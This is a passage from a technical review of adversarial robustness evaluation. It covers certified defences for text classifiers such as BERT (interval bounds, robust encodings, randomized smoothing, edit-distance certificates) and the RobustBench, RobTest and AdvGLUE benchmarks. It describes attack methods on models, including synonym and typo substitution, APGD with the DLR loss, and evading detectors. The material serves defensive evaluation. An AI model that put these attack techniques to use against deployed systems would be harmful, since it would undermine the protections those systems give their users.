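On SNLI, training on random substitutions gives almost as high an accuracy under attack as training on the bound. An attention model trained on random substitutions did better still, at 70.8%, but its certified accuracy was 1.4%, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures. In the bottom row, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is less than three points.

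Training on the bound lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Whether the added robustness justifies this loss depends on how many inputs come from attackers. Judging from the IMDB results, if every attacker used the genetic attack, the certified model would make fewer errors overall once attackers wrote more than about 11% of the reviews. Some of the loss may be avoidable, since the certified network scored only 86% on its own training reviews, which suggests it had not learned them fully, though making it deeper or wider didn't help.

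The certified network's remaining failures were also mostly on reviews it had been less sure about. When the genetic attack changed a correct answer to a wrong one, the certified network had been more than 70% confident in its original answer 14% of the time, compared with 92% for the normal network. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

### A limited number of changes

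Huang and colleagues allowed only a few changes per text. A box large enough to hold every version with three typing errors also holds texts in which every letter is wrong, so they used a tighter shape. They took every version with exactly one change and tripled its distance from the original in the space of input vectors. A text with three changes is then the average of three of these stretched points, so it lies inside the shape whose corners are the stretched points and the original. For the 26-letter review "you've seen them a million times", a shape with 27 corners contains all 2,951 altered versions. The method passes the corners through the network's first layer, takes the smallest and largest results, and uses ordinary ranges for the remaining layers.

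Exhaustive checks give the exact robust accuracy of the resulting models. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of models trained on examples from an attack.

| Allowed changes | Attack training, ordinary | Attack training, robust | Interval training, ordinary | Interval training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 typing errors, film reviews | 79.0 | 25.8 | 74.2 | 73.1 |
| 3 synonyms, film reviews | 85.0 | 74.6 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
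| 2 typing errors, news stories | 90.5 | 81.6 | 87.6 | 87.1 |

Interval training helps most where the perturbation set is large. For synonyms, where the sets are much smaller, it raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.3, which is worthwhile only if most inputs come from attackers.

All of these networks had only a few layers, and Huang and colleagues warned that the ranges would probably get looser in deeper ones. On BERT, which has twelve layers, they became useless. Jones and colleagues give two reasons for this besides depth. BERT splits a misspelt word into a different number of pieces from the original, so the two versions no longer line up position by position. Its activation function also falls before it rises, so the ends of an input range no longer give the extremes of the output. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*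 (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and listed the certified accuracy as "N.A."

### Reducing many misspellings to a few codes

Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting the inputs BERT can receive instead of changing BERT itself. Their method, Robust Encodings, replaces each word with a code before the text is passed to BERT. If all the misspellings of a word map to the same code, the adversary's choice among them doesn't change BERT's input.

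Different words can share misspellings. For example, one edit can turn either "at" or "aunt" into "aut". Putting both words in one group with a single code makes "aut" harmless, but BERT can then no longer tell them apart. Jones and colleagues started with 100,000 common words, each in its own group, and kept merging groups as long as the gain in consistency outweighed the loss of information, giving more weight to frequent words. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. Each group's code is its most common word, so BERT still receives English words.

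With one edit allowed inside every word, short film reviews have an average of 10⁹⁷ versions. After encoding, 66% of those reviews have exactly one version left, and most of the others have fewer than nine. Jones and colleagues could therefore run BERT on every remaining version, except in the 0.009% of test examples with more than 10,000, where they counted the adversary as successful.

| Task | BERT, ordinary | With encoding, ordinary | With encoding, robust |
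|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 93.8 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 59.2 | 49.8 |
| Average of six tasks | 86.2 | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The robust accuracy figures are exact, and on average they are 36 points higher than those Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser achieved against only a sample of the same misspellings. Most of the loss in accuracy comes from the encoding itself, which lowers it by ten points even without an adversary. On RTE, a small two-label task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, robust accuracy is no better than guessing. The guarantee also holds only if the first and last letters of each word stay in place.

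The approach may not extend to synonyms as easily as Jones and colleagues say. In an earlier experiment, Jia and colleagues gave one vector to all words connected by a chain of substitutes, and 19,122 of their 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Merging fewer words would avoid this, but some substitutions would then change the code.

### Randomised smoothing

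Randomised smoothing is another way to certify BERT. It builds a new classifier that makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs BERT on each and returns the most common label. If two texts produce mostly the same random copies, their label counts must be similar too, so the proof needs only BERT's outputs.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, make the copies by replacing every word at random with one from a list of up to 100 related words. Suppose the adversary swaps one word for a synonym and the two words' lists overlap by 90%. At least nine-tenths of the copies then follow the same distribution as before, so each label's share of the vote can move by at most ten percentage points. A vote of 80% to 20% can shrink to 70% to 30% at worst, and the label is safe. In general, if the overlaps for the changed words are *q*₁ to *q*ᵣ, each share moves by at most

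$$1 - q_1 q_2 \cdots q_r$$

and the label is certain to stay the same if the winner's lead is more than twice this amount. Ten words with 90% overlap would already allow a shift of 65 points, which no vote can withstand. The method works on long reviews because many synonyms have identical lists. When a chain of synonyms contains fewer than 100 words, every word in it gets the whole chain as its list, and swapping one for another has no effect on the vote.

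With BERT, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. Longer word lists make the vote more stable but garble the text. For a convolutional network, certified accuracy rose from 65.58% with lists of 20 words to 81.16% with lists of 100, then fell to 65.13% with lists of 1,000. Ordinary accuracy at those lengths was 88.47%, 88.09% and 67.54%.

Running the model on every possible copy is infeasible, so testers estimate the vote shares from a sample. The guarantee therefore holds with a stated confidence, such as 99%. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who certifies BERT this way and then deploys ordinary BERT has no guarantee.

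Zhao and colleagues combined smoothing with interval bounds in a way that keeps the intervals out of BERT:

1. A shallow convolutional network turns the review into a vector. Interval bounds give the greatest distance that any permitted substitution can move this vector.
2. The program adds random noise to the vector, passes the result through a decoder and BERT, and repeats this 30,000 times.
3. If the winning label's share of the vote is at least *p*, no shift of the vector up to σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can change the winner. Here σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 1 and *p* = 0.99 the safe distance is about 2.33.
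4. If the safe distance is at least as large as the distance from the first step, the review is certified.

Training pushes the distance in the first step below the safe distance. The paper gives a causal argument for this design. Professional critics may use more jargon and also be harsher, so a model can learn to treat jargon as a sign of a bad review, and the noise is meant to break that link. The proof needs only the interval bound and the properties of the noise, so it holds whether or not this account is right.

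The method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, with 99.9% confidence for each. Under a strong synonym attack, it scored 78.29% on IMDB, less than two points above the certified figure, while ordinary BERT fell to 5.68%.

These results look worse than SAFER's 87.35% only because the perturbation sets differ. The next table shows three papers' certified accuracy on IMDB.

| Method | In Jia and colleagues | In Ye and colleagues | In Zhao and colleagues |
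|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, convolutional network | 74.2 | 79.74 | 68.60 |
| SAFER, BERT | | 87.35 | 69.20 |
| Interval bounds and noise, BERT | | | 76.45 |

Ye and colleagues defined synonyms by their own similarity threshold. Zhao and colleagues used the substitution table of Jia and colleagues but dropped the language model that had removed substitutes unsuited to the sentence, which gave the adversary more substitutes. SAFER's certified accuracy was 18 points lower in this setting than in Ye and colleagues' tests. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to SAFER's word lists, which have to connect many unrelated words when the table is larger. Some of the difference may also come from details of how each group ran the tests. A certified accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which substitution table was used.

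### What lies inside and outside the set

A proof covers every text in the perturbation set, including any whose meaning has changed. People have rated samples from synonym attacks, but nobody can rate 10³¹ versions of a review. If some of these versions turn praise into criticism, a certified classifier will still label them as praise. The certificate then guarantees overstability, the failure to react to a change in meaning, and a model that labels those versions correctly cannot be certified.

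The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the allowed set. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word voids any certificate that covers only substitutions. Zhao and colleagues tested their classifier against paraphrases and insertions combined with synonyms, and it still scored about 74% on IMDB, but this is accuracy under attack, not a guarantee.

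*CERT-ED* certifies against edit distance, the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It smooths by deletion. Each random copy of a text loses most of its words, typically 90%, and a fine-tuned model called RoBERTa votes on what is left. An inserted or replaced word can influence a vote only in copies where it survives. If the deletion rate is *p* and the adversary makes *r* edits, all the edited words disappear from a share *p*ʳ of the copies, and those copies look the same as they would have without the edits. The label is therefore safe as long as

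$$p^{\,r} \ge 1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}$$

where *μ*₁ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and *μ*₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's. With a 90% deletion rate and shares of 95% and 5%, the largest safe *r* is 5. Even a unanimous vote gives only 6.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news items | 38 | 94.84 | 93.33 | 2 |
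| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.47 | 88.26 | 2 |
| Emails, for spam detection | 228 | 98.02 | 97.81 | 6 |
| News, for reliability | 270 | 99.16 | 98.28 | 6 |
| News, for satire | 385 | 94.22 | 92.07 | 8 |

The spam filter loses almost no accuracy and reaches the largest radius its deletion rate allows on at least half of the emails. Signs of spam appear in many places in an email, so a tenth of the words is enough to recognise it. The opinion in a film review may depend on a few words, which explains why the review classifier loses more accuracy and has a smaller radius. Six edits are still few for a spammer, who can paste in a whole paragraph of innocent text.

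*AdaptDel* raises the deletion rate with the length of the text, so each copy keeps roughly the same number of words. If a 230-word review keeps a tenth of its words, a 460-word review keeps a twentieth. The method covers over 50% more edits on average than fixed-rate methods, with a loss of at most two points of accuracy. The paper also reports that the median certified set grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the *CERT-ED* results, each additional edit makes the set at least a million times larger, because any word in the vocabulary can go anywhere. If *AdaptDel* counts in a similar way, 30 orders of magnitude amount to only four or five more words.

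Most texts in such a set are nonsense, and some reverse the meaning, since deleting "not" is a single edit. *AdaptDel* acknowledges that edit distance, which measures form, is a proxy for attacks that preserve meaning. Edit distance covers more of what an attacker might type than a synonym table does, but it also requires the same label for more texts that deserve a different one.

### Certificates for large language models

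All the guarantees so far concern classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A large language model that picks a label can be smoothed in the same way, and *CluCERT* does this for replaced tokens. When the model writes free text, it is less clear what should stay the same, because two differently worded answers may be equally good. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a classifier that sorts the model's answers into categories and takes the vote over those categories, so the guarantee depends on how well the classifier sorts them. The paper also notes that smoothing normally takes tens to hundreds of thousands of runs for each input, which is impractical for large models, and studies how much of the certified radius remains with fewer runs.

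*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers formal certificates for a different case, in which a prompt changes at random but keeps its meaning. It finds that such changes can shift a model's outputs in a consistent direction on average, and that correcting for this shift, without retraining, lets more examples pass certification. These certificates suit a developer who expects users to phrase the same request in many ways. They do not bound robust accuracy, because an adversary picks the worst phrasing rather than a random one.

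No certificate yet covers the main use of these models, which is following instructions at length. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle both images and text, finds that existing proofs apply most naturally to single components, such as the image encoder. According to the survey, certifying the whole process of generating an answer token by token in response to an instruction remains a challenge.

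## RobustBench: a standard score for image models and its transfer to text

Certified scores for text are hard to compare because each group picks its own substitution table. Image-classifier researchers agreed early on what the adversary may change, but their published scores were still not comparable because each group attacked its own defence, often weakly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame badly chosen settings and reliance on a single attack. Even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues sometimes reported inflated scores.

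Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, responded with a public leaderboard whose maintainers run the same attacks on every model.

### A fixed limit on pixel change

The best-known RobustBench leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Every pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the adversary may raise or lower each value by at most 8. A value of 100 can therefore become anything from 92 to 108. If the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an altered image *z* of an original *x* must satisfy

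$$\max_i |z_i - x_i| \le \frac{8}{255}$$

Researchers chose this limit so that the picture should keep its true label. It still allows up to 17 whole-number options for each of 3,072 values, or up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of one image. Nobody can check them all, so RobustBench relies on attacks, and the "robust accuracy" on its leaderboard is accuracy under those attacks.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

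The usual attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the model's error, then moves any value that has gone past the limit back to the nearest permitted one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\right)$$

Here *L* is the measure of error, *η* is the step size and *P* enforces the limit. Croce and Hein found two reasons why PGD can miss errors. One is that testers fix the step size in advance, and a poor choice weakens the attack. Their version, APGD, starts with very large steps. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the error or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

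The other reason is the error measure. Most testers used cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the model gives the correct class. Suppose a model gives three classes the scores 10, 6 and 2, which makes the first class about 98% probable. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of the model's decisions, but the probability becomes so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a ratio of score differences:

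$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

In this formula, *z_y* is the score of the correct class, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the scores above, the ratio is −4/8, or −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 after the multiplication. One published defence kept an accuracy of 79.67% against APGD with cross-entropy but only 41.16% against APGD with a version of the new measure.

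AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning:

- APGD with cross-entropy.
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR measure, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes.

An image counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly after all four attacks. The table applies this rule to three invented images.

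| Image | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Ship | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Horse | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Accuracy | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

No single attack brings accuracy below 67%, but the combined score is 33% because the attacks succeed on different images. The program skips an image once any attack has succeeded on it, which saves time without affecting the score. With real models, the combined score is also lower than the score from any single attack, though usually by a smaller margin. Against one defence with a claimed accuracy of 66.9%, the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 29.10% and the ensemble reduced it to 26.93%.

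### Corrected claims

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, excluding models with random components. All but one scored lower than their papers had reported. Scores fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. One model that classifies handwritten digits fell from a claimed 64.25% to zero. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original result, which had required an attack that used far more computation.

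The corrections also changed the order of the defences, as four examples on CIFAR-10 show.

| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training, 2019 | 68.7 | 36.45 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images, 2019 | 62.5 | 59.53 |
| k-winners-take-all, 2020 | 52.4 | 18.50 |
| Standard adversarial training, 2018 | 47.04 | 44.04 |

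Anyone who trusted the published figures would have replaced the 2018 method with the apparent leader and ended up with a less robust model.

### Eligible models and adaptive attacks

Some models defeat standard attacks without being robust, so Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds from the leaderboard:

- Models whose gradients are zero, for example because they round their inputs to a few coarse levels. Gradient attacks get no information from them.
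- Models with random components. Their answers vary from run to run, which makes the gradients noisy and even the definition of robust accuracy unclear.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or extremely expensive.

These rules exclude some defences that may work. Croce and colleagues accept this because they consider a reliable score more important than an open competition, and they plan to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard attack for the excluded models.

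AutoAttack is the same for every model, so it cannot replace an adaptive attack. The RobustBench maintainers argue on their website that adaptive attacks are very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. They therefore use AutoAttack as the baseline, invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and list each model's AutoAttack score next to the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved.

The program also warns the user if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. An attacker who sees the gradients should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so a further drop from this black-box attack suggests that the gradients are misleading. The k-winners-take-all model prompted this rule, because restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered the model's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

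### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It scored 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. A normally trained model scored 0% under attack and 94.78% on unaltered images.

Progress has slowed. The best listed score rose from 44.04% for a 2018 method to 65.87% for one from October 2020, but did not rise another eight points until 2024. The leaderboard had no entries dated later than 2024.

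Adaptive attacks still change the ranking. Two entries each add the same operation to a different existing model. Under AutoAttack, the operation seemed to raise one model's score from 71.07% to 72.08% and the top model's from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have been a new record. When attackers used a smooth approximation of the operation to compute gradients, the scores fell to 68.94% and 73.10%. Both are below the original models' scores, so the operation probably didn't improve either model.

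One entry far down the list has a certified accuracy of 32.24% as well as an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. But it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### Are the changes too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the standard test is unrealistically strong. They say the altered images leave such clear traces that a simple program could reject nearly all of them before they did any harm.

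Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of regular wave patterns. A small classifier learns to distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones by the strength of each pattern. One version uses the image itself, and another uses the network's internal response to it. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of altered images that the detector missed. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10, with a random forest (a large set of decision trees) as the classifier.

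| Attack | Success without a detector | Success with image detector | Success with internal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 53.33 | 47.00 |
| Carlini & Wagner | 100 | 42.67 | 40.67 |

DeepFool and the Carlini & Wagner attack both look for the smallest change that causes an error. APGD looks for any error within the limit and does not try to minimise the change. AutoAttack includes FAB, which does minimise the change, but FAB runs only on images that survive the earlier attacks. The network in this experiment had no defence, so few images, if any, can have survived them. The size of the changes therefore partly explains the large difference in the table. However, when Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test with tighter limits, they still found AutoAttack comparatively easy to detect. Detection also became easier with larger images.

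The success rates in the table leave out false alarms. The image detector caught every AutoAttack image and had an F1 score of 96.31, which implies that about 7% of the images it flagged were unaltered.

The main reply to the objection is that the detector is also a classifier, so an attacker who knows about it would look for an image that fools both programs at once. None of the attacks in the experiment tried this. A version of the detector based on logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability, would be a natural target for gradient attacks because every step of its calculation is smooth. The random forest has no useful gradient, so an attacker would need a black-box search or a surrogate. Croce and Hein note that stronger or adapted attacks had broken most earlier defences. That record is a reason to distrust a near-zero success rate from attacks that ignored the detector,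 though it doesn't show how well this detector would withstand an attack that targeted it.

RobustBench measures a fault in the classifier, which exists whether or not another program catches the altered image. Lorenz and colleagues are concerned with the whole system, and there the objection has some merit. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, because attackers need not stay within a limit on pixel changes.

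### Rival distances for text

Croce and colleagues suggest that the structure of RobustBench could also work for language. The first obstacle is setting a limit on how much an attack may change the input. For images, the limit on pixel changes is a single number that any program can check, and changes within it usually leave the correct label the same. Text has several competing measures of change, and they give different results even for a short sentence such as "This is not a good film".

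| Altered sentence | Characters edited | Words changed | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is now a good film | 1 of 23 (4%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | Reversed |
| This is not a good movie | 5 of 23 (22%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | The same |

A limit of 5% of characters allows the edit that reverses the meaning but rules out the synonym swap, while a limit of 20% of words allows both. Similarity scores, which were meant to solve this problem, rely on encoders that can rate opposite statements as close.

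Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, propose a common procedure that uses a different measure for each kind of change to the text. They call it model-centred because it starts with a model and tests which kinds of altered text the model can handle, whereas in most earlier papers researchers started with a new attack and looked for models it could fool. Their toolkit, RobTest, covers eight dimensions, each with its own way of altering text, and tests models on each dimension at several perturbation degrees, from 0 (the original text) towards 1.

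The last two columns below give the percentage of successful altered texts that annotators judged valid at degrees of 0.1 and 0.5. Three annotators voted on 50 texts for each figure. For the first three dimensions, the figures are for a version that imitates a malicious attacker. A gentler version imitates ordinary users and makes at most one change per word.

| Dimension | Change | What the degree measures | Valid at 0.1 | Valid at 0.5 |
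|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | Wrong, missing or extra letters | Characters edited | 94 | 6 |
| Glyph | Look-alike characters | Characters edited | 98 | 86 |
| Phonetic | Spellings that sound the same | Characters edited | 100 | 100 |
| Synonym | Substitutes from dictionaries | Words changed | 32 | 14 |
| Contextual | Substitutes predicted by a language model | Words changed | 44 | 20 |
| Inflection | Other grammatical forms | Words changed | 100 | 98 |
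| Syntax | A new sentence structure | Loss of sentence similarity | 28 | 2 |
| Distraction | Irrelevant text at the end | Loss of sentence similarity | 94 | 82 |

The annotators accepted a text only if it kept both its label and the meaning of the part that determines the label. This is stricter than asking about the label alone, so some of the rejected synonyms may have been valid tests.

### One model, four scores

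Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of the RoBERTa model on film reviews, news stories and hateful comments. They used 1,000 texts from each collection and made at least 100 altered versions of each text at every degree of change. One attack made its changes without using the model, while the other used the model's scores to find the important words and changed only those. For both, they recorded average and worst-case accuracy over all versions.

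The smaller RoBERTa labelled 95.3% of unaltered film reviews correctly. With typing errors from the malicious version, its results in percent were:

| Characters edited | Unguided, average | Unguided, worst case | Guided, average | Guided, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.1 | 35.5 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| 10% | 84.5 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| 30% | 65.5 | 0.4 | 53.9 | 18.8 |
| 50% | 56.9 | 0.1 | 48.9 | 7.3 |
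| Final score | 82.7 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 49.8 |

At 5%, a typical version with unguided errors hardly affects the model, but nearly two-thirds of the reviews have at least one version that fools it. The guided attack does more damage on average but less in the worst case. Chen and colleagues think this is because it changes only a few important words and so searches a smaller set of versions. RobTest reports the two attacks separately. Under RobustBench's counting rule, a review would count as correct only if neither attack fooled the model, so the combined score at 5% could be no higher than 35.5.

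The final score is a running average that starts with the most heavily altered texts and ends with the mildest:

$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

Here *θₜ* is the score at one degree, and Chen and colleagues set *β* to 0.5. This gives half the weight to texts with 5% of characters edited and a quarter to those with 10%, because they consider mild changes more likely to be valid. They recommend a smaller *β* for high-risk uses, to emphasize heavily altered text, but in this formula a smaller *β* has the opposite effect.

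The weighting works well for typing errors, which were 96% valid at a degree of 0.05 and 26% valid at 0.3. It cannot make the synonym score reliable, because only 44% of the successful synonym examples were valid even at 0.05. The formula also discounts heavy phonetic changes that would have been fair tests, since phonetic spellings were still 98% valid at 0.8. Chen and colleagues suggest that later versions could use the human ratings as weights.

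The larger RoBERTa was more robust than the smaller one in every dimension, so the procedure can at least rank two models consistently. But it produces two scores for typing errors, 21.4 and 82.7, and a developer who wants a single number has to choose between them.

### Other obstacles to a text leaderboard

RobustBench's eligibility rules would exclude much of the work on text defences. Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser and Jones and colleagues' codes both map many different inputs to the same discrete output, which blocks gradients much as rounding does in image models. Randomised smoothing breaks the rule against random components, and so does any language model that samples its answers. The maintainers of a text leaderboard would have to accept such systems and find attacks that work on them.

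The warning based on black-box success would not carry over to text either. Gradients are only a rough guide to text edits, so a black-box search can outperform a gradient attack even when the model has no fault. In pilot experiments, Chen and colleagues found no advantage in using gradients to choose which words to change. Developers of closed models also don't release the parameters that a gradient attack needs.

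The amount of computation is another difficulty. For an image that survives every attack, AutoAttack takes about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries. This is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model that reasons at length before answering.

Validity is even harder to ensure. An attack run separately on each model produces new texts, and nobody has checked whether the original labels still apply to them. With a fixed set of examples, such as AdvGLUE, people can check every text in advance, but the test then includes no search for weaknesses specific to the model being tested.

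## AdvGLUE: a fixed set of human-checked adversarial examples

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a test set made by attacking a few models once and having people check the altered texts. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks that researchers used to compare general-purpose models.

| Task | What the model decides | AdvGLUE test examples |
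|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 1,420 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 422 |
| MNLI | Whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | 1,864 |
| RTE | Whether a second sentence follows from the first | 304 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 968 |

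The examples come from fourteen sources, which the paper counts as attacks:

- Five attacks change words. Two are TextFooler and BERT-Attack. TextBugger misspells important words, SememePSO takes substitutes from a database of word meanings, and CompAttack combines several kinds of change.
- Three attacks (SCPN, T3 and AdvFever) restructure or reword a sentence.
- Two add distractions, either a phrase such as "and true is true" or random web addresses and user names.
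- Four supply examples that people wrote or produced from templates. One of these is AddSent, whose distracting sentences became QNLI examples with the correct answer "no".

Attacks that search for a damaging change need a model to test candidate changes on. Wang and colleagues used three surrogate models: a BERT classifier, a RoBERTa classifier and an ensemble of RoBERTa classifiers.

### How many examples did people reject?

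Examples from the word-changing and sentence-restructuring attacks went through four filters. Each example had to fool the surrogate model it was built against and the other two. Word-changing attacks could change at most 15% of the words, and the researchers kept the restructured sentences with the highest BERTScore similarity to the originals. Five annotators then labelled each remaining example. At least four had to agree on a label, and that label had to match the original.

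TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 fell from 95.38% before filtering to 8.97% when counting only the examples that passed every filter. Other attacks' success rates fell by similar proportions. According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of generated examples either change the meaning or mislead human annotators.

The paper's own figures don't support that conclusion, because most of the rejected examples never reached an annotator. Elsewhere the paper says that 60–80% were removed for poor transfer or too many changed words. Of every 100 sentences with which TextFooler fooled a surrogate on SST-2, about 64 failed to fool the other two surrogates, and 11 more changed too many words. Annotators saw the remaining 25. They could not agree on a label for 11 and agreed on the wrong label for five, which left nine. Annotators therefore rejected 16 of the 100, or 63% of those they saw.

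The next table follows 100 successful examples from each word-changing attack on SST-2.

| Attack | Did not transfer | Too many changes | Annotators disagreed | Label changed | Kept | Rejected by people, of those seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 58.9 | 14.7 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 65% |
| TextFooler | 63.6 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 63% |
| BERT-Attack | 66.9 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 | 52% |
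| CompAttack | 53.6 | 19.9 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 13.4 | 50% |
| TextBugger | 64.9 | 22.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 22% |

All five attacks lost roughly 90% of their examples, but people rejected TextBugger's misspellings far less often than the substitutions. The overall rejection rate does not reflect this difference in validity.

Nobody knows how many of the unseen examples people would have rejected. The 63% for TextFooler is probably too high an estimate, because the transfer filter is more likely to keep invalid examples than valid ones. If a substitution turns praise into criticism, all three surrogates should change their label, so the example passes. A change that exploits a quirk of one surrogate is more likely to be filtered out. This would help explain why the readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, who saw texts that had not been through a transfer filter, gave 86% of TextFooler's reviews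 the expected label. The limit on changed words may have had the opposite effect, by removing many invalid examples before people saw them.

Requiring four correct votes out of five also rejects some unaltered text. On ordinary MNLI pairs, the qualified annotators were right 80.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, about a quarter of unaltered pairs would fail. On SST-2, where they were right 89.2% of the time, about 9% would fail.

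Some doubtful labels remain despite the human checks. One QQP example in the paper starts with two questions that differ only in whether someone can learn mixed martial arts at 26 or at 24. The attack rewrote the first as "You can learn MMA at 24?", so both questions now ask about the same age. The benchmark still labels the pair "not equivalent", so it marks a model wrong for answering "equivalent".

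Wang and colleagues did not apply these filters to the distraction and human-written examples, because they considered them valid by design or already checked. These make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test examples, or 35%.

### The first scores

The models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2021 did well on GLUE and badly on AdvGLUE. The table gives average scores out of 100. The last four rows show versions of BERT or RoBERTa trained with methods meant to make them more robust.

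| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 |

ELECTRA had the highest GLUE score but lost more than half of it on AdvGLUE, where DeBERTa did best. Robust training made little difference. FreeLB trains a model on word vectors that an attack has shifted slightly, and SMART penalises predictions that change under such shifts. SMART raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4. FreeLB barely changed RoBERTa's average, but it raised the model's score on RTE by 17 points and lowered its score on the main part of MNLI by 19. The shifts used in training rarely correspond to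 real words, which probably explains why resistance to them carried over poorly to edited text.

The type of attack mattered too.

| Type of example | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings (TextBugger) | 31.96 | 74.87 |
| Similar words (TextFooler) | 42.02 | 65.07 |
| Restructured sentences | 44.86 | 57.41 |
| Added distractions | 24.16 | 47.22 |
| AddSent sentences | 10.53 | 54.39 |
| ANLI | 13.47 | 22.80 |

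Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to human-written examples. ANLI, the hardest source, consists of new sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model. One pair describes a Slovakian fashion model who appeared on the cover of *Vogue Italia*, and the task is to decide whether it follows that she lives in Italy. These pairs have no easier originals for comparison, so a low score may reflect hard questions rather than sensitivity to changes in the text. The AddSent row has only 57 examples, so each is worth 1.75 points.

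### The same examples for every model

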